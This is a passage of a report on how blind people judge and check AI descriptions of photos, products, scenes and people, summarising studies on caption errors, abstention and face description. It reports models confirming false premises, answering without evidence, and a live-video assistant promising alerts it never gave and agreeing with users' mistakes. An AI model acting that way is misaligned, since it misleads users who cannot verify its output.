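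Blindness itself may not explain the rest of the difference between blind and sighted raters. Sighted raters know what a car or a food label usually looks like, and can guess what a blurred photo of one shows. Some blind raters couldn't use the spreadsheet with their screen readers, so researchers read the questions and answers aloud to them, and a human voice may make an answer more convincing. With only 20 blind and 20 sighted people across four groups, a few unusual raters could also have skewed the results.

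Both blind groups gave high plausibility scores, so the short descriptions of the photos didn't make blind raters noticeably more suspicious. A description such as "a bottle on a table" can't show that an answer names the wrong brand.

Clearer evidence comes from sighted people who use software to translate their messages into a language they can't read.

### Translations into an unknown language

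In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) tested 52 English speakers on this kind of machine translation (MT). Participants saw screenshots of web forms, such as a special request to a hotel, and had to produce the same message in Czech or Estonian. They could reword the English as often as they liked while the software updated the translation. For some messages, the software also translated the result back into English, highlighted words it might have mistranslated, or suggested paraphrases. Participants rated their confidence in each translation from 1 to 5, and native speakers of Czech and Estonian later rated its quality on the same scale.

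Translating messages back into the original language raised confidence by 0.6 points but did not significantly improve translation quality. Suggested paraphrases also raised confidence, and the translations were, if anything, slightly worse. Across all 2,486 messages, the correlation between confidence and translation quality was only 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The participants were sighted, so having nothing to compare an output with is enough on its own to weaken the link between confidence and accuracy.

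The correlation is low partly because the translations were good. About 41% of messages scored 4 or 5 for both confidence and quality, which left few bad translations to be suspicious of. Average quality was 4.19 and average confidence 3.59, so the extra confidence from translating back may have brought people closer to a fair opinion of the software as a whole, though this comparison is loose because the two scales measure different things. But translating back didn't help people much to tell a good translation from a bad one.

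Speed may have misled participants about quality. One of the Czech systems was a smaller, faster copy of the best one. Native speakers rated its translations lower, at 4.19 versus 4.33, but participants were just as confident in them. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the quick responses made up for the lower quality. Participants who knew Polish or Russian, which are related to Czech, were more confident than average and produced better translations, perhaps because they could partly read the result.

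The native speakers' scores for how fluent a translation was and how well it matched the English had a correlation of 0.68. Less fluent translations therefore tended to be less accurate, although the same people gave both scores, and an awkward sentence may have lowered their opinion of its accuracy. Participants couldn't use fluency as a cue, because judging it requires some Czech.

A blind person can judge how fluent a description in her own language is, but fluency probably helps her less than these ratings suggest. Models that describe images are as fluent about unreadable labels as about clear ones, so she can't rely much on fluency to tell right answers from wrong ones.

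Other forms of help improve people's judgement. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) showed 20 sentences of Covid-19 guidance, translated into Spanish, to 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Participants decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual person's review first. They decided once without help and then again with one of four kinds of feedback. The sentences came from a dataset of deliberately altered translations, and bilingual speakers had judged ten safe and ten unsafe.

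One kind of aid highlighted suspected errors in the Spanish translation, and another was a short assessment by a language model. A third was a translation back into English. The last was a table of questions about the original sentence, with answers from both the original and the back-translation, coloured to show where the answers differed.

| Feedback | Correct decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
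|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Language model's assessment | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Question table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Every aid except the highlights significantly improved people's decisions, and the back-translation and the question table, which let them compare English with English, misled them least often. Participants couldn't tell this from experience, and rated the language model's assessment as equally helpful (all three scored 4.39 out of 5), although it led them to abandon a correct decision nearly twice as often. They were also generally better at recognising good translations than at catching bad ones.

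These results may seem to conflict with those of Zouhar and colleagues because the tasks were different. Half of the Spanish sentences contained errors serious enough to need review, and many of those errors would show up in a back-translation. The Czech and Estonian messages were mostly fine, so a back-translation could reveal fewer errors, and participants had to improve the message as well as judge it.

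The English speakers could read the original. A blind person can't see the photo being described, just as the Spanish-speaking neighbour who receives the translation can't read the English. Ki and colleagues point out that back-translation would not suit her, because it turns the text into a language she doesn't know. A second Spanish translation of the English, made by a different system, would help her more. For a blind person, the equivalent is a second description of the same photo from an unrelated model.

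## Errors in AI descriptions of objects and scenes

A blind person can notice an error in a description only if the description conflicts with something she knows, feels or hears. Her chance of noticing depends on the kind of error, and AI descriptions of objects and scenes contain at least five kinds.

A model may invent details that aren't in a photo. Given a blurred photo of a tin of kidney beans, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash described sliced strawberries in syrup, with a blue Dole logo and a picture of the fruit. The example comes from *It's trained by non-disabled people*, which combined a survey of 86 blind and low-vision people with a test of four models on product photos. Respondents had heard a pregnancy test described as a pen and green beans as spark plugs. People can often notice mistakes this large because the description doesn't fit where the object is kept, but a tin of strawberries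 feels just like a tin of beans.

A model may recognise the kind of object but misread a detail. One respondent's app identified tinned pears as peaches, to which the respondent's husband is very allergic. In *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the same photo under two sets of instructions. It gave a temperature setting as 73 degrees in one description and 77 in the other. The real setting was 75. Each answer sounds plausible alone, so a user who cannot check the setting would have to hear both to know that at least one was wrong.

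A model may leave out important information. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a South Korean 500-won coin with a red-crowned crane on it. A model described an elegant coin with a bird in flight and some inscriptions. The description contains nothing false, but it omits the coin's value.

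A model may also answer a question when the photo doesn't show the answer, as Gemini did with the expiry date on the packet of cheese. Unless such an answer is absurd, a user can't tell from its wording that the photo doesn't support it.

The last kind of error is agreement with a false assumption in the question. Karamolegkou and colleagues asked models about objects that did not appear in a video. When asked what was written on a parcel, one model answered "Amazon". An answer like this confirms what the user already believes, so checking it against what she knows will only make her more confident.

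The survey roughly measures how often users notice some of these errors. Captions lacking critical information had the highest mean on its six-point scale. Partially correct captions averaged 3.32, captions with extra incorrect details 3.01 and completely made-up captions 2.66. Made-up captions are easier to notice than partially correct ones, so the real difference in frequency between the two is probably larger than the difference in their ratings.

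### Why blind people's photos are harder to describe

Someone who can't see the phone's screen can't easily tell whether a label is in focus, fully in the frame or the right way up. Two-thirds of the survey respondents who answered the question said taking a good photo was the hardest part of getting a description, and most respondents needed two or three attempts. The app Seeing AI beeps to help people bring a barcode into view, but 27 people described mixed or bad experiences with the beeps and only 14 described good ones. When an app reported that a photo wasn't good enough, only six of the 86 respondents were very or extremely confident that they knew why.

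Blur makes small print illegible before large print, so a brand name often stays legible when the flavour or strength doesn't. Meta's Llama 3.2 read only "Lemon Head" from a blurred image of a box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends sweets. Rotation also makes fine text harder for models to read.

When a badly framed photo cuts off part of a label, the model fills in the rest. GPT-4.1 and Gemini correctly identified a bag of Tide Pods from the letters "Tid" and "DS". In a badly framed photo of a 12-pack of Sprite Zero, all four models recognised that the drink was a "zero" variety, but GPT-4.1 named Dr Pepper and the other three named Pepsi. Guessing is useful when the visible part of the label matches only one product, but the listener can't tell how much of the name the model read and how much it guessed.

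Small differences in framing can affect whether a model identifies an object. All four models failed to identify a box of Mucinex, a medicine for chesty coughs, in a photo that was blurred, turned on its side and missing half of the first letter. Three of the four identified it in a second photo that was also blurred and sideways but showed the whole "M". The person taking the photos would not have felt any difference between them.

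### Accuracy on good and poor photos

To test the models, the researchers used photos from VizWiz, a public collection of pictures that blind people took. They chose 1,859 photos of single products that sighted people could identify. Of these, 729 had no flaws and 1,130 had problems such as blur, bad framing or rotation. The researchers recorded the product, brand and variety in each photo, then judged all of the models' 7,436 captions by hand without knowing which model had written which. A caption counted as correct only if it included all of these details and had no major errors.

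| Photos | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| One flaw | 460 | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
| Two or more flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| All flawed photos | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

GPT-4.1's error rate rose from 1.5% on good photos to 25% on flawed ones. Sighted people had identified every product, so the flawed photos still contained enough information. The researchers suspect that the models' training data included few blurred pictures.

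In the earlier example of a medicine with an accuracy threshold of 0.91, GPT-4.1's answers would be accurate enough to act on for clear photos but not for flawed ones, and the user often doesn't know which kind she has taken. Yet 39 of the 86 respondents said they would rely only on AI to read a medicine label most or nearly all of the time.

These figures don't translate directly into everyday accuracy. The researchers left out photos that people couldn't make sense of, and real users take those too, which suggests that everyday accuracy is lower. They also scored a caption that omitted the flavour the same as one that named the wrong flavour, so the figures don't show how many errors would have misled someone. The researchers told the models to avoid vague language, which may have discouraged them from expressing doubt. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues point out that most large models have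 probably seen the VizWiz photos in training, since the dataset has been public since 2018. Models released after the study may cope better with poor photos.

### Five tests based on what users need

Karamolegkou and colleagues surveyed 106 people with visual impairments about what they wanted from AI and what went wrong. Of these, 87% used AI for visual help or would consider it. Inaccuracy was a major complaint, and respondents often said they struggled to verify answers. The researchers then put openly available models through five tests. The number of models is 12 in the paper and 13 in Hildebrandt's article about the medicine boxes, which reports on the same study. No test included all of them.

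| Test | Main result |
|---|---|
| Describing photos, some showing culturally specific things | About a third of the cultural captions inspected from two leading models were accurate but generic |
| Answering questions about photos | Best score 75.6% in English and 44.9% across 34 languages |
| Reading braille from an image | One of eight models could do it |
| Naming objects in videos by blind people | 52% to 70% for everyday objects, 21% to 44% for assistive ones such as braille displays |
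| Answering questions about those videos | 56% to 78% on what objects looked like, 46% to 64% on where they were, 8% to 18% when the video didn't contain the answer |

Of the seven models given the video question test, LLaVA-Video had the highest score for describing objects (78.2%) and the lowest for recognising that a question had no answer (7.7%). So a user who can't check the output can't infer from a model's good descriptions that it will decline to answer when it lacks evidence.

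Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, told Hildebrandt that the most difficult questions get the most confident answers. The scores show that models usually answered when they should have declined, but they don't measure how confident the answers sounded. Another AI model scored both video tests, so small differences between models mean little. The tested models are also from an older generation, and none was a leading commercial system.

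### Answering without evidence

Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines to answer. In 2024, Huh and colleagues reported a recall of 0.82 for GPT-4V and 0.14 for Gemini on the 38% of their questions that were unanswerable.

A breakdown of the answers' content in the same paper makes GPT-4V's figure look less impressive. GPT-4V admitted failure on 59% of the unanswerable questions, but also on 38% of the questions that people could answer. The human experts did so on 56% and 6%, so they were much better at reserving their doubts for unanswerable questions. Experts and GPT-4V often combined the admission with a guess, such as saying that the colour suggested pasta sauce but the text wasn't legible.

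Both models are now out of date, but tests show that their successors still tend to answer questions that have no answer. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, altered science questions and long documents to make some questions unanswerable. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5 declined 4.9% of the unanswerable science questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2%. When the instructions stated consequences for wrong answers, the models declined 37% and 42%, respectively.

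The models tended to decline when the image or text was missing, but when the evidence was degraded or contradictory, they tried to interpret it. Blind users often ask about photos with blurred labels, the kind of degraded evidence that models are least likely to decline. The test didn't use blind users' photos, so it can't show how often models try to interpret such photos in everyday use.

He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, first gave models a photo and a question without hinting that they could decline to answer. Eight open models declined an average of 11.4% of the unanswerable questions, and three closed commercial models declined 16.3%. When the models were then asked whether each question was answerable, the open models identified 78.0% of the unanswerable ones and the closed models identified 94.9%, but the closed models also called nearly a third of the answerable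 questions unanswerable.

He and Chen examined the internal signals of one small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, just before it began to answer. In its later layers, the signals for answerable and unanswerable questions were clearly different, even when the model went on to answer both. The model therefore seems to contain information about whether a question can be answered, but this information doesn't affect its answer. The researchers suspect training causes this, since it mostly rewards models for producing an answer.

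The rates of 11.4% and 16.3% probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary use. The researchers discarded questions whose wording hinted at whether they were answerable, and kept only 926 unanswerable questions from a pool of 30,386 answerable and unanswerable ones. They also used ordinary photographs not taken by blind people. Because the three tests used such different questions, they can't show whether models have become better or worse at declining to answer since 2024.

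An app's behaviour also depends on instructions that its users never see. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on questions that couldn't be answered from an image, including some with false premises. Telling the models to refuse when the evidence was insufficient, or simply when they shouldn't answer, raised refusals by 18 to 45 percentage points. Placing the same instruction after the question instead of before it changed the refusal rate by up to 15 points. Two apps built on the same model could therefore guess at very different rates.

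### Live video and moving scenes

Unlike a photo, a live scene changes while the user asks about it. An answer that was true when she asked can be false a few steps later, and she has no fixed picture to show anyone afterwards.

In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) studied eight blind or low-vision people using the mode OpenAI released in December 2024, in which ChatGPT talks with the user while the phone's camera runs. The tasks included sorting spray bottles, finding an umbrella in a room and locating the stairs on an unfamiliar floor. Two researchers walked with each participant for safety.

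ChatGPT did well when the scene was still and the answer was in view. Of three chocolate bars, it correctly picked the one with the most cocoa. When glare hid a label, it told the participant to tilt the bar away from the light, then read the text.

The AI did much worse at keeping watch. One man asked it to tell him when it could read the main label as he turned a spice bottle. It agreed, then stayed silent while he turned the bottle all the way round, and he guessed that it couldn't read the label. Another man said he doubted that it would describe anything new unless he asked. It replied that it could see the camera feed in real time and would describe what it saw as he moved. He moved the camera, heard one description and then nothing more, and said, "It's lying to me."

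All eight participants tried and failed to get continuous descriptions from the AI. One woman instead asked repeatedly whether the AI could see the umbrella, and found the umbrella on the eighteenth try.

Failing to give a promised alert is a dangerous omission, because a user who has asked an app to warn her about obstacles will reasonably take its silence to mean that the path is clear. One participant asked ChatGPT for such warnings while walking through the building. In this mode, ChatGPT described only what people asked about at that moment, so its silence did not mean that the path was clear.

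Directions were also mostly inaccurate or unclear. ChatGPT told one woman there was a staircase behind her, though her camera was pointing forward and there was no staircase there. It also tended to agree with users, so it sometimes confirmed things that were wrong. The phone's screen briefly showed a warning against using the mode for live navigation, but screen readers couldn't read it out.

Participants did not rely on the directions alone. One compared them with what he could hear, and another reached an entrance by walking towards a light she could partly see and listening for people coming in. A person moving around may have more of these independent checks than someone holding a box. The study had only eight participants and tested one early product, so it can show what kinds of errors occur but not how often. Later live modes may fail less.

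### Why rarer errors can be harder to catch

As models improve, the remaining errors may be those that users are least likely to notice. Captioning software in 2016 described a politician on a stage as a skateboarder, while newer models often confuse one tinned fruit with another. This is an inference from examples, and models still make large errors, such as describing beans as strawberries.

Suppose an old app is right 80% of the time and its user notices 60% of its errors. In 1,000 descriptions, it makes 200 errors and she misses 80. A new app is right 96% of the time, but its errors are so plausible that she notices only 10% of them. In the same number of descriptions, it makes 40 errors and she misses 36. She is much better off with the new app for everyday questions, although she is more likely to miss any given error.

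Her estimates of accuracy also change. Counting only the errors she noticed, she would think the old app was right 88% of the time and the new one 99.6% of the time. In the earlier example of the heart tablets, a mistake would lose her 1,000 and a right answer would gain her 10, so acting on an app's description makes sense only if the app is right at least about 99% of the time. She would therefore act on the new app's description of the tablets but not on the old one's. Because the new app is actually right 96% of the time, each such decision loses her an average of 30.4 (0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 1,000), compared with nothing if she leaves the tablets alone. The more accurate app leads her to a worse decision because she misses a larger share of its errors.

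All these numbers are invented, and the effect would disappear if she noticed most of the new app's errors. The effect also depends on her judging the app only by her own experience. A published error rate for photos like hers would correct her estimate, but one averaged over good photos would make it worse.

### Why omissions are the least visible

Omissions had the highest frequency rating in the survey, even though a missing detail, unlike a false one, can't clash with something the user knows. The respondents' examples help to explain this. One wanted the colour of a lipstick and heard everything on the packaging except the colour, and another heard "beans" without the type. They noticed these omissions because they were looking for those particular details. A listener who never thought to look for an allergy warning wouldn't notice that the description had left it out.

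Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues estimated how often a description lacks what the user wants. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 92 photos that blind people had submitted with questions, but withheld the questions. The researchers judged each description mainly by whether it answered the question the person had asked, and 63% passed. When they also gave the model four questions that other blind people had asked about similar pictures, 76% passed. The photos were the same, so the difference came mostly from which details the model included. The figures are rough because the researchers judged their own system.

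When an app doesn't mention something, a listener may take that as evidence that it isn't there, and sometimes she is right to. Suppose one in ten ready meals contains nuts, and an app that sees the label mentions nuts 80% of the time when they are listed. If it doesn't mention them, the chance that the meal contains nuts falls from 10% to about 2%. With an app that mentions listed nuts only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%, so the omission is weak evidence. She can't easily learn which kind of app she has, because a description that leaves out the nuts sounds exactly like one of a meal without them.

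The extra questions also helped the model point out missing information. One photo showed a food product, and its owner had asked how much sodium it contained. With the questions from other users, the model added that no nutritional information was visible in the photo. It still couldn't give the amount, but the owner would have known that the photo didn't show it and could have turned the packet round.

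## Descriptions of people

People don't have labels that a user can photograph to check an app's description, as packets of food do. If an app describes a stranger as about forty, another photo won't settle the question, and a sighted friend can only guess too.

### Visible, inferred and judged claims

A description of a person usually mixes three kinds of claim. Any sighted person can confirm a visible claim, such as a red coat, by looking. An inferred claim, such as one about age, gender, ethnicity or mood, is based on what is visible but goes beyond it. A judged claim, such as "attractive" or "professional", applies a standard, and two people with different standards can disagree about the same photo without either being mistaken.

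Suppose a blind woman gives an app the profile photo of a new colleague and hears these five sentences (the example is invented):

| Sentence | Kinds of claim | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A woman in a red coat is standing at a bus stop. | Coat and bus stop visible, gender inferred | A sighted person for the coat and the bus stop, the colleague for her gender |
| She is in her late thirties and South Asian. | Both inferred | The colleague |
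| She is smiling and happy. | Smile visible, happiness inferred | A sighted person for the smile, the colleague for her mood, if she remembers it |
| She is holding a white cane because she is blind. | Cane visible, blindness inferred | A sighted person for the cane, the colleague for her sight |
| She looks elegant and professional. | Judged | Nothing, though other people may share the opinion |

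The listener hears all of this in one tone, and the first sentence puts an inferred claim beside two visible ones. A sighted person looking at the photo would probably make some of the same inferences, but she would see the evidence for them. If she put the colleague in her late thirties because of a few grey hairs, she could see how weak that evidence was. The blind listener hears the conclusion but not the mention of grey hairs, so she can't tell a well-supported inference from a stereotype.

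A sighted friend is therefore a good independent check on the description of the coat but a poor one on the person's age, because she would be guessing from the same photo and the same grey hairs might mislead her too. But the listener could question her. Dey and colleagues point out that a relative who misdescribes a scene may admit to being unsure, and can look again.

### What blind people want to know about others

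Blind people often want the inferred claims as well as the visible ones. Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020), in *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people about images from seven kinds of source, including news sites, dating sites and office software, and found that their preferences varied with the source. Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, report that on social networks the interviewees wanted to know people's gender, race and physical appearance. Stangl, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions*, considered the reader's goal as well as the source. Someone shopping for a jacket and someone choosing a date might want different information from the same photo.

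For *It's Complicated* (2021), Bennett, Gleason and colleagues interviewed 25 screen reader users who were also people of colour, non-binary or transgender. The interviewees depended on descriptions of other people and were themselves unusually likely to be misdescribed.

Nineteen of the 25 participants said that appearance mattered when a conversation turned to race, gender or disability. One of them, a Black DeafBlind man, had argued online with a Black activist, who told him he was talking to her the way men typically talk to women. He hadn't known she was a woman. Another participant, who is Indian, found out by chance that a co-worker was Black when the co-worker complained about her pay. The participant wished they had had such conversations earlier. A third distrusted hair products if she couldn't tell whether the model in the advertisement had hair like hers.

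Some participants argued, on grounds of equality, that blind people should get information comparable to the clues sighted people pick up from a photo. They said that leaving it out suggests blind people don't need it or don't use it to make judgements.

The same people rarely gave this information about themselves. Of the 22 who posted photos at least monthly, only three regularly mentioned their own race, gender and disabilities to people who knew them. Most assumed that their friends already knew what they looked like. That seems reasonable, but it isn't true of blind friends who have never been told.

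Several participants also worried about hearing too much. A sighted person who looks at a photo may notice the hat first and never think about race. A description that always opens with race makes it the first thing the listener learns about everyone. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, a 2023 paper on software that tags images, argues that tags influence what stands out to people in an image. So a true claim can still give a distorted picture because of where it appears or how often.

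Limiting descriptions to what is visible doesn't solve the problem either. The artist Lior Zalmanson ran famous photographs through Facebook's description software for a 2017 exhibition. The software described a picture of President Kennedy's car in Dallas moments before his assassination as "Ten people, car", which is accurate but nearly useless.

### How people want others to describe them

Nineteen of the participants Bennett and colleagues interviewed knew that others had misrepresented them, and 13 said it had affected them badly. It hurt non-binary and transgender participants most. Nine of the 11 reported serious effects, compared with four of the 17 people of colour (three participants belonged to both groups).

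24 of the 25 preferred concrete visual details to identity labels when a describer can't find out how someone identifies. Bennett and colleagues illustrate this with a photo of someone walking down a street with a cane. A describer who knows the person's preferences might write "a Black, disabled, non-binary person". One who doesn't might write "a person with darker skin" and then mention the short mohawk, the glasses and the cane. For friends, the name alone might be enough.

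This advice gives the listener the evidence and lets her draw the inference, which restores some of what she loses when she hears only a conclusion. It works less well for someone who has never seen people's features. Seventeen of the participants had visual memories of them, and the others presumably had to rely on what they had learned through words. One man asked what "medium skin tone" means to someone who cannot perceive colour. Some thought that words such as "light" and "dark" encouraged prejudice based on skin shade. A few non-binary and transgender participants wanted describers to state their gender, if they got it right, and two participants thought that a sighted describer who had made an assumption should share it.

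Software that does guess can be very inconsistent. At the time of the interviews, Seeing AI sometimes estimated the age and gender of people in photos. One participant, who is neither a man nor a woman, tried it on pictures of themselves, and it described them as a happy-looking 35-year-old woman and a happy-looking 50-year-old man. Others played with the feature at parties, and one woman's daughter and her friends were delighted to hear that they looked 16. They could laugh at the guesses because they knew the right answer, but someone who gives the app a stranger's photo may have no way to tell whether its guess is wrong.

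Participants disagreed about whether companies should release AI that describes appearance:

- Six favoured releasing it and improving it later.
- Nine wanted companies to hold it back until they had dealt with bias, though they hoped for a later release.
- Ten doubted that it was appropriate at all, given how companies use data and how widespread discrimination is.

One participant in favour of release said, "I favor something rather than nothing." Another feared that biased descriptions would shape blind people's views of others without their being able to notice. Sighted people pick up biased impressions too, but they also keep seeing people who contradict those impressions.

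These proportions can't be generalised. Bennett and colleagues recruited largely through leaders of activist groups and acknowledge that their participants were probably more aware of AI bias than most. The interviews also took place before chatbots could describe photos, so participants were partly judging products that didn't exist yet.

### Reading mood from a face

Facebook's first description software never used the word "happy", because the company considered it too dependent on context. Research on emotion supports that caution. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence on what facial movements reveal. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but expressions vary a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals. The same expression can also accompany different emotions or none, as when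 someone scowls while concentrating. Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry.

Suppose that people scowl in 30% of the moments when they are angry and in 10% of the moments when they aren't, and that they are angry in one moment out of 20 (the last two figures are invented). In 1,000 moments, they would scowl in 15 of the 50 when they are angry and in 95 of the 950 when they aren't. Only 15 of the 110 scowls, or about 14%, would come from anger. A model that detected scowls perfectly would therefore be wrong about six times in seven if it reported each scowl as anger.

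A model describing a photo can guess people's moods from their surroundings, such as balloons or a coffin, as well as from their faces. This context should improve its guesses, but the model can misread it too. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Beyond Alt Text* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a caption about people "smiling at a party" for a photo of three people in suits at a funeral. A listener would find this caption hard to doubt because the party explains the smiles.

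In a face-to-face conversation, a blind person can check a description of someone's mood against that person's voice, which is independent and often good evidence. This isn't possible with a photo, and a single frame of a silent person on a train is little better.

### One's own appearance

People's Daily's *帮助视障群体“看到”更多生活* (2026) reports on a visually impaired couple at a wedding-dress fitting. They asked AI glasses to describe the dress in detail and to say whether the woman was in the middle of the screen. Both questions concern visible facts, unlike whether the dress suited her, and a shop assistant could have answered either.

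*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research, which found that blind people's human helpers suited subjective questions such as fashion advice, while AI was typically used for "objective" tasks such as reading. Apps now answer subjective questions too. Vision Australia (2026) describes "AI mirrors", which give blind people feedback and advice on their make-up, clothes, hair and face shape. Before these apps, blind people often depended on others for this information.

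Blind people can still check many answers about their own appearance. If an app reports sauce on a woman's chin, she can wipe it off and feel the napkin. Make-up is harder to check because touching it may smudge it. *More than One Step at a Time* (2025) studies blind people's make-up routines. Five professional make-up artists reviewed videos of the routines and answered the participants' questions. The paper recommends hands-free, conversational help that follows the routine as it happens. Feedback at each step also helps because uneven foundation is easier to fix before the blusher goes on.

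*BlindSpot*, a design for an intelligent mirror based on GPT-4, turns some judgements about appearance into claims about visible differences. The user can upload a photo of how she normally looks, then a second photo for the software to check for food stains or smudged make-up. A sighted friend could confirm the answer to "Does this differ from my usual look?" but not to "Do I look good?" The method only works if the first photo is a good one, and she may need a sighted person to tell her whether it is.

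The threshold for acting doesn't work for a claim that is purely a matter of judgement, because an opinion about someone's face shape isn't right or wrong in the way that a dose is. Experience can't teach a user how far to trust such claims either, since she will never discover an error. She needs to know whose standard the app applies. When she asks her sister about an outfit, she knows her sister's taste and can allow for it. A model's judgements depend on the text and images in its training data and on what its developers rewarded, and she can't easily find out what those judgements favour.

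The model's descriptions may also flatter a blind woman who asks about her appearance. The live video mode that Chang and colleagues tested tended to agree with its users, and a model that did the same about appearance would approve of most outfits. She would learn little from its praise, and might wear something to an interview that a friend would have talked her out of. A harsh verdict could do more lasting damage. A sighted woman who is told that her face is too wide can look in a mirror, compare it with other faces and decide that the remark was silly. A blind woman can ask other people, but if she used the app to avoid asking them, she may have no other opinion to compare with the verdict.

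There is some evidence that blind people's picture of themselves depends heavily on what others tell them. Eleven of the participants in the 2021 interviews had made a cartoon avatar, most with Apple's Memoji, and several found it difficult because they weren't sure what they looked like. One woman guessed that her skin had cool undertones but had no idea how cool. Others relied on remarks people had made over the years, or on stereotypes about how people of their race look. Another participant pointed out that an AI description often gives a blind person her first image of a photo, so she has to unlearn it if it turns out to be wrong. This is presumably harder when the photo is of herself.

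None of this shows how often AI mirrors harm anyone's self-image. Vision Australia notes that research on how they affect body image is still under way, and the effect could be positive or negative. A woman who can now check her lipstick without asking for help may feel better about her appearance, however the app describes her face.

### Leaving claims out

Companies have often suppressed inferred claims. Facebook introduced automatic photo descriptions in 2016, and Hanley and colleagues reconstructed its rules from public sources. Thirty people picked out the prominent things in 200,000 photos. Facebook took the 200 most frequent concepts and dropped 103, including gender, "young", "happy" and concepts that were hard for software to learn. The remaining 97 included "baby", "beard" and "jewelry", from which a listener could draw conclusions about age and gender.

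The software then mentioned a concept only if it was at least about 80% confident, and for a few sensitive concepts Facebook required up to 98%. Race could in principle appear if the software was confident enough, but Facebook left gender out altogether, in effect treating no level of confidence as sufficient. By the earlier formula for acting on an output, if the software's confidence matched its accuracy, an 80% threshold would make sense when a wrong label does four times as much harm as a right one does good, and a 98% threshold when it does 49 times as much.

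Much of the harm in that calculation falls on the person in the photo, who doesn't want to hear that Facebook has got their race wrong, and some falls on Facebook, while the benefit goes to the blind reader. A reader who considered only her own interests would choose a lower threshold, which is one reason users and companies disagree even when they agree about the software's accuracy. Facebook's project lead defended the policy by saying sometimes "no data is better than bad data". The blind accessibility specialist Chancey Fleet called the resulting descriptions "famously useless in the blind community".

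In 2020 Google stopped its image-labelling service from returning "man" or "woman", saying that nobody can infer a person's gender from appearance. As of April 2021, Amazon's service still sorted faces into male and female.

Human describers could avoid some of these errors by asking the people in the photos, and AFB and Bennett and colleagues all want AI to assist human authors instead of replacing them. But in 2019 only about 0.1% of images on Twitter had a description. Without AI, most photos would realistically have no description.

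### The dispute over faces

Naming someone from their face is also an inference, and it raises a privacy problem that guessing someone's age doesn't. Facebook at first left face recognition out of its descriptions, although blind users had asked for it, and later added it for people who opted in. It ended the feature in November 2021, when it shut down its face recognition system. Facebook said the software had named people in about 4% of photos.

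In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop general sales of software that inferred emotion, gender and age from faces, but would keep using such features in Seeing AI, its app for blind people. The inferences were no more accurate in Seeing AI than elsewhere. Microsoft evidently thought the benefit to blind people justified keeping them.

The dispute became public in 2023, when Be My Eyes was testing an app based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Early versions described faces, but the app later stopped doing so. Jonathan Mosen, a blind user in New Zealand, told the *New York Times* that he should have the same access to information as a sighted person. In September OpenAI reported that testers wanted to know what they and the people they met looked like. As a compromise, OpenAI let the app describe faces without identifying anyone by name. The company said it hoped one day to let blind people identify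 others as sighted people do.

Smart glasses make the privacy objection stronger, because the person in view may not know a camera is on. In 2024 two Harvard students connected Meta's glasses to a face search engine and used them to look up strangers' names and home addresses. A tool built for blind users would give the same ability to anyone who wore it. Bennett and colleagues cite critics who warn that accessibility can serve as an excuse for surveillance.

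False identification is a further objection, even apart from privacy. Suppose a blind man's glasses recognise his friends 99% of the time and mistake 1% of strangers for a friend (invented figures). If he passes two friends and 200 strangers at a station, the glasses will on average name about two people correctly and two wrongly, so about half the people he greets by name would be strangers. At a dinner with ten friends and no strangers, the same glasses would hardly ever embarrass him.

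The argument from equal access is strong, but it doesn't justify identifying everyone. A sighted man at the station recognises his friends and perhaps a famous actor, but he doesn't know the strangers' names, so a blind man doesn't need them for equal access. Friends can also agree in advance to be identified. This fits the wishes of 24 of the 25 people interviewed in 2021, who wanted control over how AI describes them and a say in whether it analyses them at all. Seeing AI has taken this approach by letting users save the faces of people they know. But software can't pick out a friend in a crowd without also analysing the strangers' faces, even if it discards the results at once.

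The published rules of the main developers, in the versions current in 2025, mostly concern identification and the handling of face data:

- OpenAI's usage policies ban building face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them. They also ban inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
- Anthropic's guide for developers says that Claude refuses to name people in images.
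- Google's policy for generative AI prohibits tracking people without their consent, and using biometric data without consent where the law requires it.

These rules still allow the app to tell a blind woman that her new colleague is a happy South Asian woman in her late thirties. If she asks for the colleague's name, the app may refuse to give it, although the name is the only one of these details that the company's staff directory could confirm.

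## How blind users check descriptions, and how many errors they catch

Blind people have found many ways to check AI descriptions without sight. For example, they can confirm a colleague's name in a staff directory, which doesn't depend on the photo that the app described. Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 people about such checks in autumn 2023. All but one were totally blind, although some could perceive light. The checks work only for some facts, and most require time, a loss of privacy or a favour from someone else.

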